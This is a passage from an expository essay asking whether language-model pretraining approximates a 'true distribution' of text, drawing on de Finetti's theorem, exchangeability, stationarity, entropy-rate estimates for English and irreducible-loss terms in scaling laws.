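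The simplest defence makes no metaphysical claim. A generating distribution may be an idealisation, like the frictionless surfaces in physicists' calculations, that is justified by good results. Höltgen and Williamson accept this for very stable settings such as gambling devices and pseudo-random number generators. A pseudo-random number generator is a deterministic program, so anyone who knows its starting value can work out each number in advance, but for everyone else its output behaves as if it came from a fixed distribution. Similarly, the probabilities in roulette are stable only for players without prediction equipment, since the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon beat casinos at the game with hand-made devices.

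Text sampled from a language model also belongs in this group, since a random number generator picks each token according to the model's probabilities. It has a definite p for someone who knows the model, the prompt and the settings. Some training corpora now contain such text, but people choose the prompts and decide what to keep, so the p for each generated passage doesn't determine a p for the corpus.

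Höltgen and Williamson are much less categorical about ordinary text than about predictions about people. They say that not all of their arguments apply to language modelling, and that many languages may be stable enough to make the assumption of a generating distribution harmless. This seems right for grammar and common phrases, which change slowly. It is less clear for the 500 words about the tap, where the only things that recur and could be stable are the patterns a model finds in other texts. Good test results also don't always support this defence. If developers hold back a random part of their collection, a model will tend to have similar losses on that part and on other text it hasn't seen from the same collection. The random selection is enough to explain this, however the collection was produced. Good predictions of text from later years or other sources would be better evidence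 of a stable process, and the income models did worse at that kind of prediction.

### Why would outcomes reveal a chance?

Suppose that chances do exist, as basic facts over and above what happens. Statisticians know how to reason about them from data. Let θ be the unknown chance that "sat" follows "the cat", and suppose the data contain s cases of "sat" and r cases of "ran". The usual rule for updating one's credence in each value of θ is

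credence(θ | data) ∝ θˢ (1 − θ)ʳ × credence(θ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Take a reader who is equally confident that θ is 1/2 and that it is 3/4. After three cases of "sat" and one of "ran", the factor θˢ(1 − θ)ʳ is 0.0625 for 1/2 and 0.105 for 3/4, so the reader's credence in 3/4 rises from 0.5 to 0.63. With more data, nearly all the credence ends up close to the observed frequency.

Schwarz doesn't dispute the rule, but he asks why it works if the chance is a fact separate from the outcomes. He imagines God creating a world by turning a dial to set the chance of heads and then choosing the outcome of every toss. Any sequence of outcomes is compatible with any setting other than 0 or 1, so even a coin strongly biased towards heads can land tails every time. If the two choices are independent, why should an equal number of heads and tails make anyone confident that God set the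 dial near 1/2?

Calling such a sequence improbable with the dial at 0.9 can mean two things. It can mean that the sequence has a low chance, which only describes the dial setting again. It can also mean that we should not expect the sequence, which assumes that our expectations should follow the chances. The updating rule depends on this assumption, which is a version of what Lewis called the Principal Principle: someone who is certain that heads has chance θ, and knows nothing else relevant, should believe to degree θ that the coin will land heads.

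A realist can accept the principle as a basic rule of rational thought. Any account of learning has to start from some underived rule, so this is a drawback of the view but doesn't make it contradictory. Schwarz objects that this would be an odd rule to start from, since it would require facts of one kind to guide our opinions about entirely separate facts. The best-system account avoids this objection because it lets outcomes help determine the chances, but it has the undermining problem. Schwarz prefers to treat chance as a projection of our credences about outcomes, an idea that goes back to the statistician Bruno de Finetti.

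### Existence and need

Höltgen and Williamson argue against the common inference that true distributions must exist because machine learning works. They compare it to the reasoning of the nineteenth-century statistician Adolphe Quetelet, who found that crime rates in a country hardly changed from year to year and explained this with an abstract "average man". The average man was not needed to explain the stable rates. Similarly, Höltgen and Williamson show that learning theory's guarantees hold almost unchanged when a finite population replaces the distribution.

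Whether learning needs chances is a separate question from whether chances exist. Herrmann and colleagues write that they lean towards thinking chances don't exist, but they argue only that ordinary statistical reasoning works without them. In the comments on their essay, a reader called TAG objected that a probability can be in people's heads and in the world at the same time, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other. Herrmann agreed that the argument doesn't rule out chances, and mentioned GRW, a version of quantum mechanics in which they are fundamental.

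Someone who says that pretraining approximates the true distribution of text is claiming that such a distribution exists. A developer training a model relies on the more modest assumption that a model with a low loss on the corpus will also have a low loss on text it hasn't seen.

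## What does de Finetti's theorem put in place of a true distribution?

A developer who expects a low loss on the corpus to carry over to unseen text assumes that the two are alike in some way. People usually express this by saying that both came from the same distribution. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti instead expressed it as a symmetry in a person's beliefs. According to *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics* (Cifarelli and Regazzini, 1996), he worked out the idea between 1927 and 1931 at the national statistics institute in Rome. His paper *La prévision* (de Finetti, 1937) later helped revive Bayesian statistics, which treats learning as updating credences.

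### Beliefs that ignore order

For de Finetti, a probability is one person's degree of belief, which shows in the bets that person would accept. Suppose someone would pay 6 euros for a ticket worth 10 euros if a coin lands heads, and another 6 euros for a ticket worth 10 euros if it lands tails. If they buy both, they lose 2 euros however the coin lands. De Finetti and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey independently found that people can rule out guaranteed losses like this only if their degrees of belief obey the rules of probability. As Gillies explains in *The subjective theory*, two reasonable people with the same evidence can still have different degrees of belief.

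Someone's credences about a finite sequence of outcomes are exchangeable if reordering the outcomes never changes the sequence's probability. For three coin tosses, heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads must have the same probability. Three heads may have a different probability, because reordering can't change the number of heads. Credences about an infinite sequence are exchangeable if those about the first n outcomes are exchangeable for every n.

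Exchangeable outcomes need not be independent. A reader of the essay by Herrmann and colleagues gives the example of a lake that contains only carp and bass, in unknown proportions. Every carp someone catches makes them more confident that the next fish will be a carp, so for them the catches are not independent. The catches are still exchangeable, because the order in which the carp and bass came makes no difference to them.

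### The theorem and an example

De Finetti's theorem applies to infinite sequences with two possible outcomes. If a person's credences about such a sequence are exchangeable, there is exactly one weighting μ over the numbers from 0 to 1 for which

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ θʰ (1 − θ)ᵗ dμ(θ)

where x₁ to xₙ are any n outcomes, with h heads and t tails. The expression θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ is the probability of those outcomes if every toss independently lands heads with probability θ. The integral averages it over all values of θ, using the weights μ, which statisticians call the mixing measure. The person's credences therefore match those of somebody who believes that the coin has a fixed chance of heads and is unsure what it is. Yet the theorem assumes only that order doesn't matter to them.

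Suppose μ is uniform, so that every value of θ has the same weight. The probability of heads, heads, tails is then

∫₀¹ θ² (1 − θ) dθ = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12

The probability of heads, heads, tails, heads is ∫₀¹ θ³(1 − θ) dθ = 1/4 − 1/5 = 1/20. Dividing this by 1/12, the probability of heads, heads, tails, gives a credence of 3/5 that the next toss will land heads. Someone certain that the coin was fair would give heads, heads, tails a probability of 1/8 and would still give heads 1/2 on the next toss.

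The 3/5 is a posterior predictive, the probability of the next outcome averaged over hypotheses weighted by the evidence so far. With a uniform μ, the probability of heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2). One can follow this rule without thinking about θ. It gives 1/2 for heads on the first toss, 2/3 for heads after one head, and 1/4 for tails after two heads. The product of these is again 1/12.

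A device can follow the rule without having a fixed chance inside it. An urn starts with one white ball and one black ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned together with a new ball of the same colour. The proportion of white balls changes after every draw, and the probability of white, white, black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. Someone who saw only the colours could never tell this urn from a device that picked a θ at random at the start and kept it fixed.

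The theorem also removes the puzzle about God's dial. When we condition exchangeable credences on some outcomes, the usual updating rule changes the weight on each θ in proportion to θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ. For de Finetti, this rule follows from exchangeability and the ordinary rules of probability, without the Principal Principle, because θ is only a way of writing down beliefs about outcomes.

Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage later extended the theorem to outcomes of nearly any kind, as Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024) recount in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*. In the general version, the average runs over whole distributions:

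P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ Q(x₁) × … × Q(xₙ) dμ(Q)

Each Q is a candidate for the "true distribution" of a single item, and μ weights the candidates. Suppose a reader thinks that only "sat", "ran" or "slept" can follow "the cat", treats the occurrences as exchangeable, and gives equal weight to all distributions over the three words. After three cases of "sat" and one of "ran", the reader's posterior predictive probabilities are 4/7 for "sat", 2/7 for "ran" and 1/7 for "slept". The observed frequencies are 3/4, 1/4 and 0. A reader with a different μ would get different probabilities from the same four cases.

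### Drawing from a growing urn

Schwarz sketches a proof that compares coin tosses to draws from an urn. Suppose a person has exchangeable credences about N tosses, and exactly 60 percent of the tosses land heads. Given that percentage, the person considers every arrangement of the heads and tails equally probable. Their credences about the first few tosses are therefore the same as for drawing balls without replacement from an urn in which 60 percent of the N balls are white.

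With ten balls, the probability of white, white, black is 6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8, or 0.167. With 1,000 balls, it is 600/1,000 × 599/999 × 400/998, or 0.1442. Returning each ball before drawing the next would make the draws independent, and the probability would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.144. Returning the balls therefore makes less difference as the urn gets larger.

The person doesn't know the proportion of heads in the N tosses, so their credence in heads, heads, tails is an average of that sequence's probability under each possible proportion, weighted by how confident they are in each. Their credence about the first three tosses can't depend on N, so we can let N grow. As it does, the draws without replacement approach independent draws, and the weights on the proportions converge to the mixing measure μ.

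This proof shows that θ is the proportion of heads in an infinite sequence of tosses. Someone with exchangeable credences is certain that this proportion will settle at some value. The earlier doubts about infinite series of tosses therefore apply to θ as well.

### Sequences that end

For finite sequences the theorem can fail. Suppose an urn contains one red ball and one black ball, and someone draws both. Red-black and black-red each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable. If they were a mixture of independent draws, with θ as the probability of red, the probability of two reds would be the average of θ². That probability is zero, so all the weight would have to be on θ = 0. But the probability of two blacks is also zero, which would require all the weight to be on θ = 1, so no such mixture exists.

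In a mixture of independent draws, drawing a red ball can never make the next one less likely to be red, but in this urn it makes a second red impossible. Nor can the two draws be the start of a longer exchangeable sequence, because any two draws in that sequence would have to differ in colour, and with only two colours, at least two of any three draws must match.

The same kind of formula works if the weights can be negative. A weight of 2 on θ = 1/2, with −1/2 each on θ = 0 and θ = 1, reproduces the urn's probabilities exactly. But nobody can have a credence of −1/2, so these weights can't represent a person's uncertainty about a chance.

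Finite exchangeable sequences, however, are always mixtures of draws without replacement. The unknown quantity is then the make-up of the whole sequence, such as how many of 1,000 tosses land heads. This is an ordinary fact about the world, and it corresponds to the population reading of the target.

The original theorem is nearly right for the first few items of a long exchangeable sequence. In *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), the statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved a limit on how far the distribution of the first k of n exchangeable items can be from the nearest mixture of independent draws. On the 0-to-1 scale used earlier for total variation distance, the distance is at most ck/n if each item has c possible values, and at most k(k − 1)/(2n) however many values there are. For the first ten of 1,000 coin tosses, the first bound is 0.02. The bounds in the paper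 are twice as large because its scale runs from 0 to 2.

The second bound holds because drawing with replacement can differ from drawing without it only if the same ball comes up twice. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs of draws, and each pair has a 1/n probability of being the same ball, so the probability of any repeat is at most k(k − 1)/2n. For the urn with two balls, the bound is 1/2, exactly the distance between its draws and the nearest mixture.

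The approximation is much worse when all the items are different. For 1,000 draws from a million distinct items, the second bound is 0.50. A lower limit that Gavalakis and colleagues cite shows that no mixture of independent draws comes closer than 0.39. With a billion items, the second bound falls to 0.0005.

### "Probability does not exist"

De Finetti concluded that science can do without objective probability. In the preface to the 1974 English edition of his *Theory of Probability*, he wrote in capital letters that probability does not exist and compared belief in it to belief in phlogiston, the cosmic ether, and "Fairies and Witches". He meant objective probability, since degrees of belief do exist.

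He also thought determinism was irrelevant. Someone guessing the entries in a table of digits should have the same credences whether the digits are random or come from the decimal expansion of π, provided they can't tell which. Similarly, the next word of a blog post published last year is already fixed, but a reader who hasn't seen it can still be 40 percent confident that it is "plumber".

In a passage of the preface discussed in *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, de Finetti calls the "objective" definitions of probability useless in themselves but accepts them as auxiliary devices. So someone can count cases and use the frequency to help form a credence, even though the credence isn't about that frequency.

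Herrmann and colleagues apply this view to machine learning. They suggest interpreting the assumption that data are i.i.d. as a statement of exchangeable beliefs rather than a description of how the world produced the data. Similarly, a doctor who gives a treatment a 60 percent chance of success has seen or read about enough patients for her mixing measure to be concentrated near 0.6, and nothing in the drug has to correspond to that number.

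On this view, a developer can treat the items in a corpus as i.i.d. draws from an unknown p and do all the usual calculations, while regarding p as a device for organising beliefs. This works only if the developer's beliefs have the required symmetry, and beliefs about documents or tokens probably do not.

### Talking about chances anyway

Schwarz notes that a strict follower of de Finetti, who rejects objective probability altogether, has no beliefs about chance and wouldn't even say that radium atoms have a half-life. By the same reasoning, such a person could not say that a language model is close to the true distribution of text, or far from it. Diaconis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms have written that "nothing is lost" if we dispense with chance. Schwarz thinks this is an exaggeration, because chances also appear in scientific laws.

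Schwarz develops a milder version, which philosophers would call quasi-realist. He tries to justify talk that sounds realist without accepting the metaphysics that usually goes with it. He begins by accepting that μ is the person's credence about the chance, so if μ gives a weight of 0.7 to values of θ above 1/2, the person is 70 percent confident that the coin favours heads.

People also have beliefs that combine chances with outcomes, such as the belief that the coin favours heads and will land heads at least once in the next three tosses. Schwarz extends the credences to cover these by multiplying the weight on each θ by the probability of the outcomes given θ. With a uniform μ, the combined belief has probability

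∫ [1 − (1 − θ)³] dθ from 1/2 to 1 = 31/64

or about 0.48. These extended credences add no new opinions about what will happen, since the credences about outcomes fix all of them.

For the quasi-realist, someone who says that a coin favours heads is expressing an expectation of more heads than tails, and a few tails would hardly change that expectation. The quasi-realist can also deny that chances depend on what people think. A person can be certain that opinions have no effect on radioactive decay, so their extended credences imply that radium would not decay more slowly if everyone believed that it did.

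In an optional last step, Schwarz makes the account more objective by proposing that there may be one correct set of starting credences, or a small number of such sets, that a rational person ought to have. A scientist could then be wrong about a half-life even if their credences were consistent. "The true distribution of text" could likewise be shorthand for what someone with the correct starting credences would believe. However, nobody has written down the correct starting credences for text, and de Finetti would have denied that there are any.

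### What the theorem doesn't settle

De Finetti's theorem is compatible with the existence of chances. A realist who believes in a fixed but unknown chance also has exchangeable credences, and the theorem describes those credences equally well. But using the formula successfully isn't evidence that such a chance exists, since people who reject chances would use the same formula.

Exchangeability also depends on what a person knows. Another reader of the essay by Herrmann and colleagues points out that someone's beliefs about coin tosses would stop being exchangeable if they learned the exact starting conditions of each toss. The unknown θ is therefore relative to a person's state of information, whereas realists usually think of a chance as the same for everybody.

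A more serious difficulty is that people need not have exchangeable credences. In a blog post, Schwarz (*De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*) imagines 20 outcomes that alternate perfectly, starting with heads. Most people would expect heads next. He compares this with an irregular sequence of ten heads and ten tails, after which heads and tails seem equally likely. Exchangeability requires the same prediction in both cases, because one sequence is a reordering of the other. With a uniform μ, the predicted probability of heads is 11/22, or 1/2.

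Mathematicians have proved versions of the theorem for weaker symmetries. One version allows each outcome to depend on the one before it. Schwarz doubts that this is enough, because he thinks a rational person would have some credence in all kinds of patterns, and such a mixture has no interesting symmetry.

He suggests a repair. Suppose someone gives credence 1/1,000 to the hypothesis that the coin alternates forever, starting with heads, and the other 999/1,000 to an exchangeable sequence with a uniform μ. The 20 alternating outcomes have probability 1 under the first hypothesis and about 1 in 3.9 million under the second. After seeing them, the person is more than 99.9 percent confident that the coin alternates. After the irregular sequence, the person rules out that hypothesis and gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss. The person's overall credences aren't exchangeable, but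 the part that concerns unpatterned sequences still has de Finetti's form.

The repair gives up the claim that belief in chances simply reflects the symmetry of rational belief. De Finetti's account now covers one hypothesis among others, and the person needs another basis for deciding how much credence to give it. Solomonoff's universal prior, Schwarz's own example of an attractive objective starting point, makes the difficulty worse. It favours sequences that a short computer program can produce, and it almost never assigns the same probability to sequences of the same length.

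In *De Finetti's Gambit*, Schwarz therefore tries to explain the symmetry by the limits of human minds. Fifty coin tosses have about 1.1 quadrillion possible results, and no brain could store a separate credence for each. It is far easier to store a mixing measure, which may need only two numbers, and to add 1 to one of them after each toss. Schwarz conjectures that brains do something similar, and that this is why chances seem real to us. He offers no psychological evidence for this. Even if the conjecture is correct, it explains why people have such credences but doesn't show that they are right.

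### Can two people disagree forever?

De Finetti thought that probabilities are always judgements, but he wanted those judgements to be rigorous and to use all the available information. Critics have long complained that his view lets people believe whatever they like. The philosopher Alan Hájek, whom Berkovitz quotes in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, wrote that it permits beliefs "that we would normally call crazy". Berkovitz replies that this objection confuses what probabilities are with how one should arrive at them.

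De Finetti thought that some people judge better than others. According to Gillies, he used to ask his students for the odds at which they would bet on Italian football matches, and he invited the porter to join in. The porter was nearly always the most successful, because he knew more about football than anyone else.

But two careful people could still begin with different symmetries. Schwarz imagines two scientists who have seen the same data on radium-227, yet one concludes that its half-life is 42 seconds and the other that it is 42 years. The standard Bayesian reply is that opinions converge as people see more of the same evidence, so only someone with very strange starting credences could end up at 42 years.

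This works well for people who share a symmetry. Suppose that after h heads in n tosses, Anna, who has a uniform μ, predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2), while Ben uses (h + 9)/(n + 10). Before the first toss, Anna gives heads a probability of 0.5 and Ben gives it 0.9. After 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, she gives it 0.300 and he gives it 0.306.

Convergence also requires starting weights that don't rule out the long-run frequency of heads. If Ben had been certain that θ was either 0.5 or 0.9, he would have concluded from the same tosses that it was 0.5, and he would have kept that conclusion even if 30 percent of all later tosses landed heads. If he had put all the weight on a single value, no number of tosses would have changed his forecast.

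People who assume different symmetries can disagree more as evidence comes in. Suppose Clara tracks whether each toss differs from the one before. She treats these switches as exchangeable, with a uniform mixing measure for how often they occur. If the coin alternates, she and Anna agree about the first toss but disagree about every later one. After 1,000 tosses, Anna has seen 500 heads and 500 tails, so she gives each side a probability of 1/2 on the next toss. Clara has seen 999 switches in a row, so she is 99.9 percent confident of another.

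We can still compare how well Anna and Clara predicted. Over the 1,000 tosses, Anna's total loss is about 1,005 bits and Clara's is about 11. This comparison uses only their predictions and the outcomes, with no true distribution. It can't prove to Anna that Clara will do better on the next 1,000 tosses, because that depends on how those tosses land, and Anna already has credences about that.

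## Is text exchangeable?

Anna and Clara saw the same coin but made different predictions because Anna treated the tosses as exchangeable and Clara treated the switches as exchangeable. With text, the exchangeable items could be tokens, documents or whole websites. De Finetti's theorem gives a weighted average of distributions over single items, so an unknown "true distribution" would be a distribution over whichever kind of item we chose.

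### Tokens and documents

Tokens within a document are a poor choice of exchangeable unit, because exchangeability would make "the cat sat on the mat" and "mat the on sat cat the" equally probable. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) studied the effect of order by counting repeated blocks of characters. In "banana", the two-letter blocks are "ba", "an", "na", "an" and "na", so two of the five are repeats. In a novel of 586,533 characters, some blocks of nearly 60 characters occurred more than once. In a shuffled copy, repeats disappeared quickly as the blocks got longer, much as they do in a series of coin tosses.

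Exchangeability is more plausible for whole documents than for tokens. If a reader's credences about an infinite sequence of documents don't depend on the documents' order, de Finetti's theorem applies, and each candidate distribution Q assigns a probability to every possible document. Tokens within a document can still depend on each other to any degree. Suppose recipes make up 5 percent of documents under one Q and 30 percent under another. A reader who finds 300 recipes among the first 1,000 documents will move nearly all the weight from the first Q to the second. Q corresponds to the unknown p in the theory of pretraining.

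The assumption of an endless series matters. Olmo 3's developers had 9.7 billion documents left after removing duplicates. Diaconis and Freedman's second bound guarantees that beliefs about that many documents are within 0.01 of a mixture of independent draws only if those beliefs extend to an exchangeable series of about 5 × 10²¹ documents. Eight billion people writing one document per second would take about 19,000 years to produce that many. With a shorter series, only the finite version of the theorem is sure to hold.

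### What shuffling can and can't do

Developers usually shuffle their training files. In *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), Luo, Zheng and colleagues describe shuffling a pool of public code once and training their models on longer and longer opening portions of it. To anyone who doesn't know the result of the shuffle, every order of the documents is equally probable. The shuffled sequence is therefore exchangeable, whatever the documents contain and wherever they came from, and a short portion tends to resemble a longer one.

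But a shuffle only affects documents already in the pool. The code in this pool dates from November 2023 or earlier, so it can't include a program written in 2025. Luo and colleagues tested their models on a company's internal code, which wasn't in the pool either. To expect a low loss on that code, we have to believe that it resembles public code, and shuffling gives us no reason to believe that.

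### Dates, replies and copies

The symmetry between past and future documents fails in several ways. For example, someone reading web pages in order of publication would find no mentions of COVID-19 in 2018 and many in 2020. After a long run of pages that mention it, they would expect the next page to mention it too. They would be less sure if they had read the same pages in a random order, whereas under exchangeability the order wouldn't affect their prediction.

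Order also matters for replies. "Thanks, the new washer fixed it" is a likely message after a question about a dripping tap, but an unlikely one before it. Treating the whole conversation as a single item removes this problem. But articles also quote other articles, and reviews quote books, so merging all the texts that respond to each other may leave one enormous item, with no other items to reorder.

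Exchangeable items can repeat, so duplicates alone don't rule out exchangeability. But copies break the symmetry when they appear soon after the original, as copies of news stories do, because a copy is then more likely in some places than in others. A corpus with its duplicates deleted can't be a mixture of independent draws, because such a mixture always gives some probability to drawing the same document twice. In this respect it is like the urn with one red ball and one black ball. The discrepancy is negligible for long documents, which would hardly ever match by chance, and larger for very short ones.

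Machine-written text makes recent documents different from older ones. Tanaka-Ishii compared 100 long texts from each of four GPT models with human-written texts of similar length from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books. The human texts had a stable pattern of repetition, while the pattern in the GPT texts varied with model size. A corpus from 2026 may contain a lot of text from such models, which a corpus from 2016 doesn't contain. The models were also trained on earlier documents, so their output depends on those documents.

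A person can instead ignore order only within groups, such as pages from the same source and month. This is a form of what Schwarz and others call partial exchangeability, which requires symmetry under only some reorderings. The mixture is then over lists of distributions, one for each group. Pages from 2026 help predict pages from 2027 only to the extent that the person believes the two distributions are related.

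### Weaker symmetries

Other symmetries let the order of tokens inside a long text matter. Under Markov exchangeability, a sequence's probability depends only on its first item and on how many times each pair of adjacent items occurs. The sequences HHTHT and HTHHT both start with heads and contain the pair HH once, HT twice and TH once, so they must have the same probability. HHHTT also has three heads and two tails, but its pairs are different, so its probability can differ.

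If someone with such beliefs is also certain that the sequence will keep returning to its first item, their credences are a mixture of Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next item depend only on the current one. An observer of one long history from one of these chains can learn how often each item follows each other item in that chain, but not the chain's weight in the mixture or anything about the other chains.

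Text isn't a Markov chain in which each token depends only on the one before it. After "the keys to the cabinet", the right verb is "are", because of a word four places back. Longer contexts have a large effect. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) trained networks on artificial text from a Markov chain whose probabilities came from pairs of tokens on educational web pages. It estimated that the lowest loss a network could reach was 5.40 nats per token on the artificial text and 3.18 on the actual web text. A chain could instead make each token depend on the previous 500, but nearly every 500-token string occurs only once, so a single history would contain no frequencies to learn from.

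Stationarity is weaker still. It requires only that the probability of a given string not depend on where in the sequence it starts, so it allows some patterns that exchangeability excludes. For example, a small credence that a coin alternates forever is compatible with stationarity if it is split equally between starting with heads and starting with tails. But extra credence in heads on every prime-numbered toss would violate stationarity, because that pattern depends on where the count begins.

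A stationary process is ergodic if the frequency of every string in a single endless history is certain to settle at that string's probability. According to the ergodic decomposition theorem, every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones. The statistician Cosma Shalizi notes in the notebook page *Exchangeable Random Sequences* (2012) that de Finetti's theorem is a special case of this theorem.

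Suppose an author tosses a fair coin once, then writes in English forever if it lands heads and in Polish forever if it lands tails. The process is a mixture of two ergodic processes, each with weight 1/2. A reader who sees the English text can learn the frequencies of English strings but, however much they read, cannot learn that Polish had probability 1/2. Dębowski (2024), in *Information Theory and Power Laws for Language Models and Stochastic Processes*, calls this kind of permanent outcome "frozen randomness".

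Dębowski also has a model in which facts about the world are frozen in this way. The model has an endless list of yes-or-no questions with fixed answers, and each statement in a text picks a question and gives its answer. Two statements about the same question therefore always agree. Each possible set of answers corresponds to a different ergodic process. A reader gradually learns the answers, but not how probable they were before they were fixed. Similarly, reading more about France will confirm that Paris is its capital, but won't reveal how likely it was that the capital would be Lyon instead.

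If text comes from a stationary process, its true distribution could therefore be either the whole mixture or the ergodic process that our own history belongs to. We can learn at most the second from data. Actual text also doesn't look stationary. Letters begin with "Dear", and the vocabulary of the web changes from year to year. Joining shuffled documents and starting at a random point produces something close to stationarity, but this symmetry also comes from the shuffling.

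### The entropy rate of English

For a stationary process, let Hₙ be the average uncertainty about the next character given the previous n. A longer context can't increase Hₙ, and Hₙ can't fall below zero, so it approaches a limit as n grows, called the entropy rate. If text has a true distribution of this kind, the entropy rate is the lowest average loss that any predictor could sustain.

In 1951, the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated the uncertainty of English text by having people guess the next letter. He got about 1 bit per character, compared with 4.8 bits if all 26 letters and the space were equally probable. Shannon thought the uncertainty levelled off at around 100 characters of context. In 1990, the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg argued that the same data fitted a curve proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of characters of context, which falls towards zero as n grows.

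In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) repeated Shannon's game with four language models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model real text and recorded the code length, or loss, of the next token. The average loss is an upper bound on Hₙ, since cross-entropy is never below entropy.

On C4, a large collection of web pages, the code length was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context. Three of the four models gave almost identical code lengths beyond 1,000 characters. The researchers also used one of the models to compare C4 with English Wikipedia and a collection of poetry. The code length kept falling on Wikipedia too, but on poetry it was much higher and seemed to level off. They tested poetry only up to 2,048 tokens, or about 8,000 characters, which is half as many tokens as they used for C4 and Wikipedia.

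They also measured correlations without a model. The mutual information between two characters is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In C4 it was small but detectable at distances of thousands of characters. At long range it declined roughly as the distance to the power −0.12, so a tenfold increase in distance reduces it by only about a quarter.

These results don't determine the entropy rate. Suppose the code length is 0.60 bits per character after 1,000 characters and 0.55 after 10,000. One curve through these points levels off at 0.50, and another falls toward zero as a power of the text length. The curves differ by at most 0.004 bits between the two points. Even at 100,000 characters, the first is at 0.525 and the second at 0.504. According to Tanaka-Ishii, whether the entropy rate of natural language is greater than zero is an open question.

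Other methods give a definite number by assuming that the curve has already flattened. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter model to measure the total loss on 925 Reddit stories of about 100 to 2,500 tokens each, and fitted a straight line to total loss against length. The slope was 2.56 nats per token, or roughly 1 bit per character. Estimates were lower for children's stories and higher for poetry, so an "entropy rate of English" would also depend on the mix of genres.

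Hₙ can keep falling forever in a stationary process, so a curve that never flattens is consistent with stationarity. It is evidence against any single Markov chain with a memory much shorter than 10,000 characters, because the curve would flatten once the context was longer than the memory. In the C4 measurements, however, each sample starts near the beginning of a page, so a character predicted from 10,000 characters of context is also about 10,000 characters into a long page. If the later parts of such pages tend to be easier to predict, perhaps because they contain lists of links, the code length would fall for that reason too, and that would be a departure from stationarity.

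Scheibner and colleagues mostly interpret the falling curve as evidence that distant characters depend on each other directly. But they also describe an alternative, in which a latent variable such as the topic affects the whole document. A longer context then helps because it gives a better estimate of this variable. (Whether trained models represent topics in this way is a separate question.)

When coin tosses have a uniform mixing measure over θ, the probability of heads, the average uncertainty about the next toss keeps falling. It is 1 bit at the start, 0.777 bits after ten tosses and 0.728 after 100, and it approaches 0.721 bits without ever reaching it. This happens even though the tosses are independent once θ is known. Exchangeable tokens could therefore also produce a code length that never stops falling.

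Scheibner and colleagues calculate that the alternative requires the uncertainty remaining once the latent variable is known to be less than half a bit per character. A completely fixed variable would make the mutual information constant at long distances, but the mutual information in C4 declines slowly, which fits better with a topic that drifts.

Another limitation of using ready-made models is that a model trained on one corpus can't be expected to converge to the entropy of a different one, as Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They trained their own models on growing portions of two datasets and watched the loss at each context length n approach a limit. For short contexts, different kinds of model approached the same curve, which suggests that the curve is a property of the dataset. The curve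 fell as n to the power −0.325 for short stories written by GPT models, and −0.265 for Wikipedia articles. These experiments tested the theory only up to a few tens of tokens.

### Is there an irreducible loss?

Developers often estimate a minimum loss in another way, by training models of different sizes and extrapolating. The usual formula, from work on DeepMind's Chinchilla model in 2022, is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

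where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and researchers fit the other five quantities to their results. As N and D grow, the last two terms disappear and leave E, the "irreducible loss". An earlier formula, published by OpenAI researchers in 2020, had no such term, so it implied that the loss could approach zero.

According to *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026), the Chinchilla researchers took E to be the entropy of natural text. Many people still do. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) equates E with the conditional entropy of the next token, using the identity that splits cross-entropy into entropy and divergence. The identity holds for any p, but applying it here assumes that a p exists and that the fitted formula stays accurate at sizes nobody has tried.

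*On the origin of neural scaling laws* rejects the first assumption, arguing that the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition because "there is no true generative model". Its own estimates of E vary a lot. It reports 3.18 nats per token for models with a context of 50 tokens, 2.80 with a context of 100, and 1.82 when it refits the original Chinchilla data. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the text and the tokens differ between some of the experiments. But a short context alone would raise E, since a model that reads only 50 tokens can't get its loss below the uncertainty that remains after them.

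The choice of formula can matter even more. Luo and colleagues fitted two formulas to the same 117 training runs on code. The estimate of E was 0.2193 with the Chinchilla formula and 0.0000008 with a more flexible one called Farseer. Farseer had a slightly smaller average error, 0.82 percent against 1.03 percent. On a larger run outside the fitted data, its prediction was off by 0.1 percent and the Chinchilla formula's by 3.4 percent.

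Luo and colleagues argue that the loss floor is near zero because almost every long context in a finite corpus is unique, so the empirical distribution has an entropy near zero. But they measured the loss on different code.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) give the most recent estimate, in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They fitted a single floor to the losses of five families of models on web pages collected in August 2026, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. The best fit was 0.317 nats per byte, or 0.46 bits, less than half of Shannon's estimate. Floors between 0.260 and 0.334 nats were also acceptable. The upper end of this range is the lowest loss that any model achieved on these pages, and the lower end depends on the formula. They use the range to check how sensitive their results are to the floor, not as a confidence interval.

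Fitting one floor to all five families is better than fitting a separate one to each, but the fit assumed that the families share a floor. The floor also depends on the test. The models read at most 1,024 tokens of each page, and Scheibner and colleagues found that code length keeps falling beyond that. For a separate test on educational web text with only 512 bytes of context, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a floor of 0.41 nats per byte. They also warn that new pages can contain old quotations and boilerplate, which a model may have memorised.

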